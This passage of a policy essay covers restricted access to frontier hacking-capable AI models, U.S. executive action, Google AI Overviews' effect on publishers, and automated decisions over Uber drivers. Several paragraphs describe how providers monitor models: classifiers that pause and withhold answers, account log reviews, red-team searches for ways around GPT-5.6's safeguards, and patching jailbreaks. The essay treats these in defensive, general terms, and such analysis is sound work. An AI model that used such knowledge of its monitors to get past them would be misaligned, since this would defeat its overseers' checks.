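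The EU had no obvious way to insist. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, found it unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model that nobody offers in Europe, even if somebody uses it to hack European systems.

After the expansion the project covered about 200 organisations. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need tools like this, so at most about one in a thousand had them. Anthropic gave priority to organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of the new partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce places, but it favours large suppliers. A tax office in a country of five million would rank low on any such list, however badly an attack hurt the people who live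 there.

### What the model added

How much the excluded organisations missed depends on how much better the model was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a vulnerability from writing an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of the vulnerability.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some observers had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch attributed this partly to tests on an earlier version of Mythos and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

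At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the model came with up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a bigger search. No existing benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code was hard enough to separate these effects. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

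The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it noticeably outperformed the earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in this half of the work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which vulnerabilities matter, both of which save people time.

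A European bank outside the project may therefore have lost less than it feared. With enough money and staff, it could have used a publicly available model to find many of the same mistakes in its own software. The partners had a better model and a large budget, and Epoch's evidence suggests the budget may have mattered as much as the model. Restricting access makes more sense for writing exploits, where the improvement was clear and attackers stand to gain most. Defenders want that skill too, because a working exploit proves that a vulnerability is real.

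### Executive Order 14409 and the release of GPT-5.6

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well models can hack and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would use the testing process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, give the government up to 30 days with the model before other "trusted partners" receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

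Under section 3(c), that part of the order cannot be used to require a licence or any other permission to release a model. Trump had pulled an earlier draft hours before a signing ceremony in May. According to Just Security, that draft was also voluntary, and the main changes were cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 and adding section 3(c).

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no date by which anybody else must get it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* corrects the many press reports that described the period as a review before public release. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. It does require the Department of Homeland Security to issue guidance to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, among others, get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate." Lists of trusted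 partners tend to miss such organisations. But under its general provisions, the order gives nobody a right enforceable in court, so a rural hospital that gets nothing cannot sue under it.

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready before the agencies had finished their work. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not as tightly as it did, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy had raised concerns. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did further tests, with OpenAI's engineers on hand in Washington, and OpenAI made the model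 generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the restricted release, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

### Did the government approve the customers?

OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had told the government which partners were taking part and that it was limiting the release at the government's request. Axios reported that the government had to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported both that customers needed government clearance and that, in practice, OpenAI shared names and officials gave feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* repeated The Information's report that Altman had told staff about case-by-case approval.

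A White House official denied all this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which covered the July release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, and decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The official was right that OpenAI needed no licence. But according to an essay by okhodjaev, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead until other agencies agreed. Two weeks earlier, an export-control order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A company in that position has good reason to treat feedback on a name as a decision. Emerson would have counted that influence as power, whatever either side called the process.

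None of these accounts mentions a customer that OpenAI proposed and officials opposed, so they do not show how closely the government controlled the list. They do show that OpenAI delayed a finished product because officials asked it to, while saying publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default."

The framework that was meant to replace this improvisation is no easier to examine. The agencies finished it in early August, and the companies that attended a White House meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed it on 13 October, when it was still unpublished. People who had attended briefings described its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition, and it excludes open models. During the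 30-day review, employees would have limited access to the model, and detailed logs would record who used it. Companies that the White House had not invited did not know what the framework contained.

### What providers keep for themselves

Neither access list restricted the company that made the model. Anthropic used Mythos Preview before any of its partners did. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to have its own models search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. Few customers could afford such a test, and none could have run it before they had the model.

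A provider may also use its models to build better ones. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports two figures from Anthropic's securities filing. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and the daily amount of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. These figures measure quantity, and a model may write ten lines where a person would have written two. Anthropic gave a more direct measure in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and a model can lead a quarter of the work without making the whole go faster.

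AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet in October the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

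Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Both statements could be true if research is getting harder and help from AI is keeping the index rising at the old rate. The lab's view may also have changed in the weeks between them. All of this evidence comes from the companies. It supports the conclusion that they produce far more code than before, but it does not yet establish that early use of their own models is widening their lead.

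### How a provider learns from use

A provider also gains from its customers' use of a model, even if its own engineers never use the model themselves. OpenAI's description of the GPT-5.6 preview shows how this happens through logs, feedback and incidents.

While the model writes an answer, automatic classifiers check the text for signs of prohibited hacking or biology work. If they detect a possible violation in a high-risk case, the system can pause while a larger model reads the conversation, and it withholds the answer if the larger model decides that the answer breaks the rules. A flagged conversation can also lead to a review of others on the same account. One request to test a password system may look innocent, while fifty from the same account may look suspicious or may turn out to come from a security firm doing its job. OpenAI can tell these cases apart only because it can review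 logs from multiple conversations.

Customers can report when the model refuses legitimate work, which gives OpenAI information that the logs lack. OpenAI planned to use such reports to reduce unnecessary refusals before the general release. The 20 companies in the preview therefore had what Hirschman calls "voice", because they could influence the safeguards that everyone else would encounter two weeks later.

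When somebody finds a new jailbreak, a way of getting the model to ignore its restrictions, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes the weakness and adds the attack to its future tests. Anthropic turned what it built for its Glasswing partners into tools that it offered, on request, to other trusted security teams. It also learned of vulnerabilities that nobody had fixed yet, and for many of these it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that hides the flaw from attackers but can later prove what the company knew.

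The customer's contract limits what the provider may do with this information. OpenAI wrote that it reviews accounts in line with its terms on keeping and reviewing content. A provider may be allowed to check conversations for misuse without being allowed to train models on them. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on individual users' conversations unless they opted out, but the change did not apply to business customers. Large customers can ask for further protections, which a small clinic would struggle to negotiate. OpenAI reported that it was working with enterprises on ways to detect misuse that preserve privacy, and on safety controls that the customers would run themselves.

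### Does a head start for defenders justify the list?

The argument for selective access is that defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker needs only one vulnerability, while defenders have to find and repair many, then wait for users to install the repairs. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls Glasswing a "differential access" programme and urges policymakers to treat the growth of AI hacking skills as an urgent national security risk. By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and maintainers had already repaired those in OpenBSD and the Linux kernel that Anthropic described in April.

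Many people outside the project benefit from these repairs. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw in a browser or operating system, a clinic in Lisbon that uses it gets the update too. This is the best reply to the complaint that a private list decides who is protected, but it is only a partial one, because nobody on the list was scanning a Portuguese bank's own payment software. Access may also have given CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, an edge over smaller competitors that Anthropic did not choose.

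The head start was probably short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. But on 26 June, 80 days after Glasswing launched, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, one of the tests in Epoch's index. In OpenAI's tests on two browsers, however, Sol found the components of an attack but did not build a complete one by itself. Anthropic regarded checking, reporting and repairing vulnerabilities as the new bottleneck. A partner that found a thousand flaws in May and had repaired a hundred by July would have gained much less than the headline figures suggest.

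Somebody still had to choose who got the model first, and in April Anthropic knew more than anyone about what it could do. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually take over the work. Such a body could at least explain its choices to people with no business relationship with Anthropic.

An informal government list raises more serious objections. A company that Anthropic turned down could still try OpenAI, but the government can put pressure on both. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. No evidence suggests that this has happened, but the arrangement would permit it, and this kind of unused power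 worries Pettit. Just Security adds that large AI companies may like the arrangement, because they have access to officials and their smaller competitors do not. One law firm had already advised clients to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

Defenders of the arrangement can fairly reply that Congress had passed no law for such cases and that model development would continue without one. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants public disclosure and court review of any restriction. Some secrecy is also defensible. Publishing the NSA's tests could help developers train for them, and a full list of protected organisations would help attackers identify unprotected ones. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners or to a procedure for those who are refused.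 Publishing those would pose little security risk, and their absence is the hardest part of the arrangement to defend.

### Different models for different countries

The same dispute arises between countries. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will sell its allies delayed, monitored or weaker versions of its best models, as it has sometimes done with weapons. A provider can alter or withdraw a hosted model at any time, whereas a fighter aircraft stays much the same after delivery. The article's case for such tiers is that China could copy capabilities that American companies release to everyone, while selling weaker models widely still brings in money and influence.

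Washington risks losing allies to other suppliers. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that allies can build on American models, which they could lose at any time, or on domestic and open (largely Chinese) models that are a step behind. The Chicago article proposes keeping allies through written terms that would specify what determines their level of access, when the United States could restrict it, and what protection they have against a sudden cut-off. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit what they pass on to others.

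In January 2025 the United States published a scheme that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and model weights, with Portugal and Austria in the middle one. It withdrew the scheme that May, before the compliance deadlines. In an essay about institutions in Central Asia, okhodjaev argues that a published scheme, even an unequal one, gives a middle-tier country something to argue with, which case-by-case decisions do not. That seems right, although published tiers can also become permanent. The prediction of a full system of national tiers still rests on a few months of events. Even after the August framework, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

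In October, Anthropic introduced a different kind of tiered system, in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, depending on the work they do. The Glasswing partners move to a level called Specialized Access.

The providers gained capacity first, followed by about 50 organisations in April and about 20 in June. Outsiders came to depend on those organisations to repair shared software, though the evidence does not show how much outsiders would have lost without them. British and American government institutes could inspect the models, but as of mid-October the public still could not read the rules for early access. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request but did not. An organisation that wanted GPT-5.6 in June but was not on the list had to wait, with no published way to appeal.

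## Publishers and AI answers in search

Most of the organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI left off their lists wanted access to a model. Many web publishers instead want to keep their articles out of Google's AI answers without disappearing from the search engine that sends them their readers.

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. For most of its history, it had an informal bargain with the sites it listed. Its crawler, a program called Googlebot, visited their pages and copied the text for free. In return, the search results sent the sites readers who might see an advertisement or buy a subscription.

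AI Overviews, the summaries that Google now places above many search results, weaken the second half of the bargain. When somebody types a question, Google's systems determine whether a summary would add anything to the usual links. If so, a language model writes a short answer from relevant web pages, and a few of the sources appear beside it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) distinguishes this process from a chatbot answering from memory. AI Mode, a conversational version of search, splits one question into several searches and returns a single reply. In either case, the reader may have no reason to open the pages.

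### How many clicks publishers lose

AI overviews became a standard part of Google Search in the United States in May 2024. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that about 18% of the participants' searches produced an overview. When a results page had an overview, participants clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the overview in about 1%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

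These figures cannot show that overviews caused the difference. Google shows overviews more often for questions and longer queries, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound might not click on a result even without an overview. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the form of the query and each person's habits, but they could not adjust for what the person wanted to know. They also collected the result pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so Google may have added or removed an overview in between.

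*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoids this problem with an experiment in which a Chrome extension hid the overviews from randomly chosen users. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* gives the results from the paper's June revision, which covers 1,065 desktop users. When an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5%. Clicks on advertisements stayed flat. The overviews did not make people more satisfied with their searches.

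This is the best evidence that overviews themselves reduce clicks. It comes from two weeks of desktop use by volunteers, and people on phones may behave differently.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates the effect of AI overviews on visits to Wikipedia. Overviews became standard in the United States in 2024 but not in Germany or France that year, so the paper compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions before and after the American launch. Average monthly visits from search engines fell 15.7% per English article, from 4,222 to 3,559, and 10.8% per German article, from 624 to 557. If the English articles had lost only the same share as the German ones, they would have ended at about 3,764 visits. They ended about 5.5% below that. The same calculation with French articles gave 4.8%.

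This method, called difference-in-differences, shows causation only if nothing else made the English edition diverge from the others after the launch. The editions had followed similar trends in the five months before it, which makes that more plausible. But if English speakers took up chatbots faster than Germans did in 2024, chatbots caused some of the 5% difference.

The experiment's 40% figure covers only searches that produced an overview, whereas the 5% figure for Wikipedia is an average over all visits from search engines. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If overviews had appeared on 18% of American searches, as in Pew's data, and had cut clicks by 40%, the English edition would have lost about 3% of its search traffic. So the Wikipedia result is, if anything, larger than the experiment would predict. One possible reason is that factual questions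 trigger more overviews. Another is that Google was also introducing them in other countries during 2024.

Google argues that overviews help websites because they make searching easier and send people to useful pages, so people search more. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites had been roughly stable over the previous year and that their average quality had risen, by which she meant that fewer people went straight back to Google. She did not publish the figures behind either claim.

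A stable total would be consistent with the experiment if people now search more often, but a newspaper would still lose out if its former readers now click through to Reddit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study that found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after people encountered overviews, which cite Reddit heavily. They also describe earlier research that supports Google's side, which found that Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News was unavailable in Spain. But Google News mostly sent people to the articles, while an overview can replace the article.

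Publishers have had trouble checking the claim about quality, because Google did not tell them which visitors came from an AI answer.

### What a publisher can refuse

Google can use a web page in its AI products in three ways. It can train a model on the page, fine-tune an existing model on it (a later, smaller round of training), or give it to the model as a source when somebody asks a question. The last use, called grounding, is how today's news gets into an AI overview.

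Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI answers. Before 2026, Google had no setting that removed a site only from AI answers in search. An earlier control, Google-Extended, covers only Google's AI products outside search. A publisher could block Googlebot, but it would then lose its place in the ordinary results too. The European Commission concluded that refusing to let Google use their pages in AI answers was not viable for many publishers, according to ITdaily's *EU investigates Google’s use of online content for AI practices*.

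In June 2026 Google announced a setting in Search Console, its dashboard for website owners. *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a site can use it to leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying eligible for ordinary results. Google began testing the setting with a limited number of British sites and plans to offer it worldwide, according to *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (CBINEWS, 2026). The same article says OpenAI and Anthropic already let sites block the crawlers that gather their training data.

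| Control | What it keeps the site out of | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Ordinary results and AI answers together | Copies of the pages in open datasets |
| Google-Extended | Google's AI products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant | Use of the pages as sources for AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Search Console setting (2026) | AI Overviews and AI Mode | The site's ordinary listing, and summaries written from other sites |
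| Blocking OpenAI's or Anthropic's training crawler | That company's future training data | Anything Google does |

None of these makes a model forget what it has already learned from a page.

The new setting removes the worst penalty for refusing, but a publisher that uses it alone gains very little. Suppose a set of searches about a train strike would bring news sites 1,000 clicks without an overview and, at the experiment's rate, about 600 with one. A newspaper that opts out cannot recover its share of the missing 400, because Google can write the same summary from twenty other reports of the strike. Those clicks would return only if so many publishers opted out that Google had too little left to write from. The newspaper also gives up its link in the overview. Going by Pew's figure of 1%, it loses few visitors this way today, but it could lose more as Google changes the page. In May Google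 announced that it would combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single AI search.

### What Britain requires of Google

Britain has gone further than other countries in regulating these controls. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct in that market. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), issued on 3 June, orders Google to let publishers withhold their pages from training, fine-tuning and grounding. Google must also credit sources clearly and accurately, and it may not rank a site lower for opting out. Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers withdraw individual pages, which will allow a newspaper to withhold its investigations but leave its recipes available.

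The rules cover answers that Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Google also has to tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI answers and how often people click on them, and to label the visitors who arrive that way. Publishers can then see whether these visitors stay longer or subscribe more often than others.

Many publishers, including the BBC and the Guardian's owner, wanted the CMA to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. A site could then block the AI crawler and check its own records to see whether the block had worked. Google called this an extreme remedy. The CMA thought it would be about as effective as better controls but would cost more, since Googlebot accounted for roughly half of all web crawling in May 2025. It also pointed out that Google could still pass pages between its internal systems, so someone would have to inspect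 those systems anyway.

That is right, but separate crawlers would have let publishers check at least part of Google's conduct themselves. Under the system the CMA chose, they must rely on the CMA to do it. Google will send the CMA confidential compliance reports every six months in the first year. The CMA decided against an independent audit at the start, though it can order one later.

The requirement does not make Google pay publishers. In January, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers' content. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, was among those that asked it to move faster. By June the CMA was saying it would bring the work forward if necessary.

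### Complaints in Europe, and lawsuits

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, and whether its access to their material puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage (*Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*). A fine could reach 10% of Google's annual worldwide revenue.

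The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that in July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision, and that their answers could decide the case. The replies will be difficult to interpret. If few publishers intend to leave, Google can argue that they value being in its AI answers, while the publishers can argue that leaving on their own does them no good. The arithmetic of the train strike suggests that the publishers would have a point.

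Google's AI Overviews reached France on 22 July 2026. Within three weeks, French newspapers had complained to the national competition authority, Euronews reported in *Google AI summaries* (2026). They want the authority to make Google pay, according to Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026).

On 29 October, five more groups announced a complaint to the Commission. They represent magazines, the specialist press, independent news sites, other online publishers and digital marketing businesses, and describe themselves as the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to take part in such a case. Their public statement contains no traffic figures, and they have not published the complaint (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission's investigation was still open then. Its separate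 decision of July 2026, which fined Google €460 million over how it treats its own services in search, does not cover AI Overviews, according to Rijo (2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

Some companies have gone to court themselves. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews in a federal court in Washington in September 2025. Such a lawsuit can bring damages and force Google to hand over internal documents, but it takes years and probably costs more than most of the French complainants' members can afford.

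### Who has something to sell

Google needs publishers as a group, but it can do without almost any one of them. In Emerson's terms, Google has a large power advantage over a single newspaper because it has so many alternatives. Only publishers that Google would struggle to replace can bargain with it.

Reddit is the clearest case of a publisher with bargaining power. Its users have written millions of first-hand accounts, available nowhere else, of products, illnesses and landlords, and the company has a data-sharing agreement with Google. Large news groups can offer archives and exclusive reporting, and News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024. A small site that covers planning disputes in one town may also have unique material, but Google would lose little if the site left, and the site cannot easily afford a lawyer to negotiate. Wikipedia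 has a different difficulty, because its licence already lets anyone reuse its text for free.

A deal can also take away a publisher's ability to leave. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reports that new Google deals prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing. That may be a sensible trade if the fee is good, though the publisher will have less leverage when it renews.

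Publishers want, among other things, to be able to refuse training while accepting grounding. Google told the CMA that this would let them keep the traffic from AI answers while withholding the material that makes those answers possible, which is a fair complaint. The CMA did not require separate controls for training and grounding.

Two commentators told the CMA that no opt-out would be enough. They argued that European copyright law had already given publishers a right to refuse or charge, but that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined it. They wanted compulsory licensing instead. This would help small sites in particular, which would be paid without having to threaten anything, but somebody would have to set the price. Publishers would also have more bargaining power as a coalition, although agreeing to boycott Google might break competition law. A joint complaint to a regulator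 is a safer way to act together.

### Being named, found and quoted correctly

Publishers can lose more than income. A health ministry earns nothing from visits to its measles page, so it loses no money if an AI overview passes on its advice. But it does care whether the overview gets the advice right and names the ministry, so that worried parents know whom to trust.

Publishers fare better in being cited by AI overviews than the click studies might suggest. In Pew's data, news sites made up 5% of the sources in both overviews and ordinary results, while government websites made up 6% in overviews and 2% in ordinary results, according to Business Today's *Users are clicking less when Google shows AI Overviews on search* (2025). News organisations therefore kept their share of the links, even though people rarely clicked on them. However, Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may show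 no sources until the user taps for more, so users may not see the sites that are cited.

It is less clear whether overviews represent their sources accurately. Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of searches about pregnancy and baby care, which found overviews on 84% of the result pages. The information in them was inconsistent and often lacked medical warnings. These findings are worrying for parents, but they don't show how often overviews attribute claims to sources that never made them. Some publishers told the CMA they had seen inaccurate attribution.

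The CMA had proposed that Google measure how factual its AI answers are and publish the results. It dropped the requirement to publish, partly because no competitor would have to do the same, and now asks Google only to explain how it checks their accuracy. It also rejected a complaints procedure for misattributed material, reasoning that Google's index contains several billion websites and a significant share of them might complain.

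A newspaper that finds an invented quotation attributed to it in a Google AI overview can press the thumbs-down button below the overview. From March 2027 it will also be able to withdraw the page from overviews. Google does not have to correct the summary or reply in either case, and after a withdrawal the overview can still cover the subject using other sources. The CMA's concern about the volume of complaints is reasonable, but the CMA could have started with a complaints procedure for the few thousand sites that overviews cite most.

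### Newsrooms that use AI themselves

Many of these publishers also use language models in their own work, which makes them depend on technology companies in another way. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) reviews 209 publications on AI in journalism to see who ends up making editorial decisions. It divides editorial authority into the right to decide what to publish, the standing to have one's claims accepted as knowledge, and responsibility for the result.

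They argue that journalists hand over some of this authority without anyone deciding that they should. A headline tool is built into the publishing software and its suggestions sound like the paper's own style, so an editor with forty stories to get through accepts most of them. If a headline is wrong, the editor and the supplier can each blame the other. Other decisions move to the companies that supply the models. Managers and vendors usually introduce the tools, and the journalists who use them have little say. Exposure also varies with the size of the newsroom.

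The review covers many kinds of work, including journalists' reports of their own worries, and Sorrentino and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have organised the material differently. The review makes a good case for how authority could shift but cannot show how much authority has already shifted. Sorrentino and colleagues see some promise in letting journalists help design the tools, but warn that such consultation can be a token exercise.

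Google can now answer questions using other people's pages, and its advertisers lost no clicks in the experiment. Publishers that depend on search traffic need Google far more than it needs any one of them. They cannot see how it selects or summarises their pages, though the British rules entitle them to data on views and clicks. Those rules also let publishers opt out of Google's AI answers and remain in search, but nobody is required to hear an appeal from a publisher that stays in the AI answers and is misquoted.

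## Appealing an automated decision: platform drivers and insured patients

A driver in the European Union can ask for a person to review software's decision to close her account, and an American patient can appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for care. Their protection depends heavily on whether the appeal works, because both would find it hard to leave instead. The driver may still be paying for the car, and a patient in a nursing home cannot change insurers within days.

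### How software sets a driver's pay

The ride-hailing company Uber used to base fares in Britain on the distance and duration of the trip and keep a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began to replace this system with dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for every trip. The software takes account of the route, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. On a £40 fare, a driver who used to get £30 may now get £18, or £42 if Uber is willing to lose money on the trip.

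The driver can accept or decline an offer, but she does not see what the passenger will pay, and Uber forbids her to ask. Around the start of 2025 the app began to show drivers Uber's average cut for the week, but not its cut on each trip. Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver," based partly on how drivers behave. Some drivers accept jobs they don't want because they suspect, but cannot confirm, that declining a bad offer brings them fewer offers afterwards.

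### What the drivers' own records showed

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines how Uber drivers' pay changed, using records that Uber had to hand over under data protection law, which lets people in Britain and the EU demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, requested the data for 258 UK drivers, and the Oxford researchers pooled the records, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A typical response contained 40 to 45 disorganised files with no trip numbers, so the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times.

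Adjusted for inflation, Uber drivers' hourly pay fell, though the size of the fall depends on what counts as work. Uber pays for the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. By that measure, average pay fell 3%, from £37.01 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £35.91 in the year after. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld the view that drivers are also working while they are logged in and available. With that time included, average pay fell 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. Drivers paid for fuel, insurance and repairs out of these amounts.

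The two measures differ because of waiting time. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. An idle driver costs Uber very little, and passengers get a car sooner when more drivers are waiting. Of the 114 drivers whose records covered both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Uber had already responded to media reports that it took as much as 47% of the fare on some trips. A spokesman said that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for many years. Binns and colleagues found that the average did stay at 25%, but the median rose to 29% and Uber took a larger percentage of the more expensive fares. An average of percentages does not show this. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the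 £50 that passengers paid, or 34%. The researchers estimated that what Uber kept from each hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in the two years to February 2022 to £11.70 after March 2023. Inflation may account for some of that rise.

The evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested it on another's, using a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 scored -54 on 2023, and they concluded that drivers' experience might no longer help them. But in their table, a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024, so some old patterns seem to have survived. A fare field in Uber's records changed its meaning in February 2022, which may have distorted the 2022 model's predictions if it used that field. Models trained on 2023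 also predicted 2024 well, so pay is not random, although a driver working alone doesn't have thousands of other people's trips to learn from.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of other changes, such as an influx of new drivers. Their volunteers were also a small share of Uber's 100,000 British drivers and may have been unusually dissatisfied. The finding that Uber's cut varies is the firmest, because it follows directly from how the new system works.

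### When an account closes

Losing an account hurts a driver more than lower pay on each trip, because it ends all her income from the app. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software checked European drivers for signs of fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete, and could suspend the accounts of drivers it flagged. Low passenger ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, sometimes to permanent removal without any human involvement.

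The authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for these decisions and for failing to inform drivers properly about them, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber is appealing. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers it suspended for suspected fraud, and a few days without income can matter to someone with a car loan.

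The fine rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect somebody's life. It allows exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a person who has consented can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, traces the case to a complaint in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The fine came six years later and does not replace the income they lost. A Swiss digital rights group that helped them is preparing a class action for compensation.

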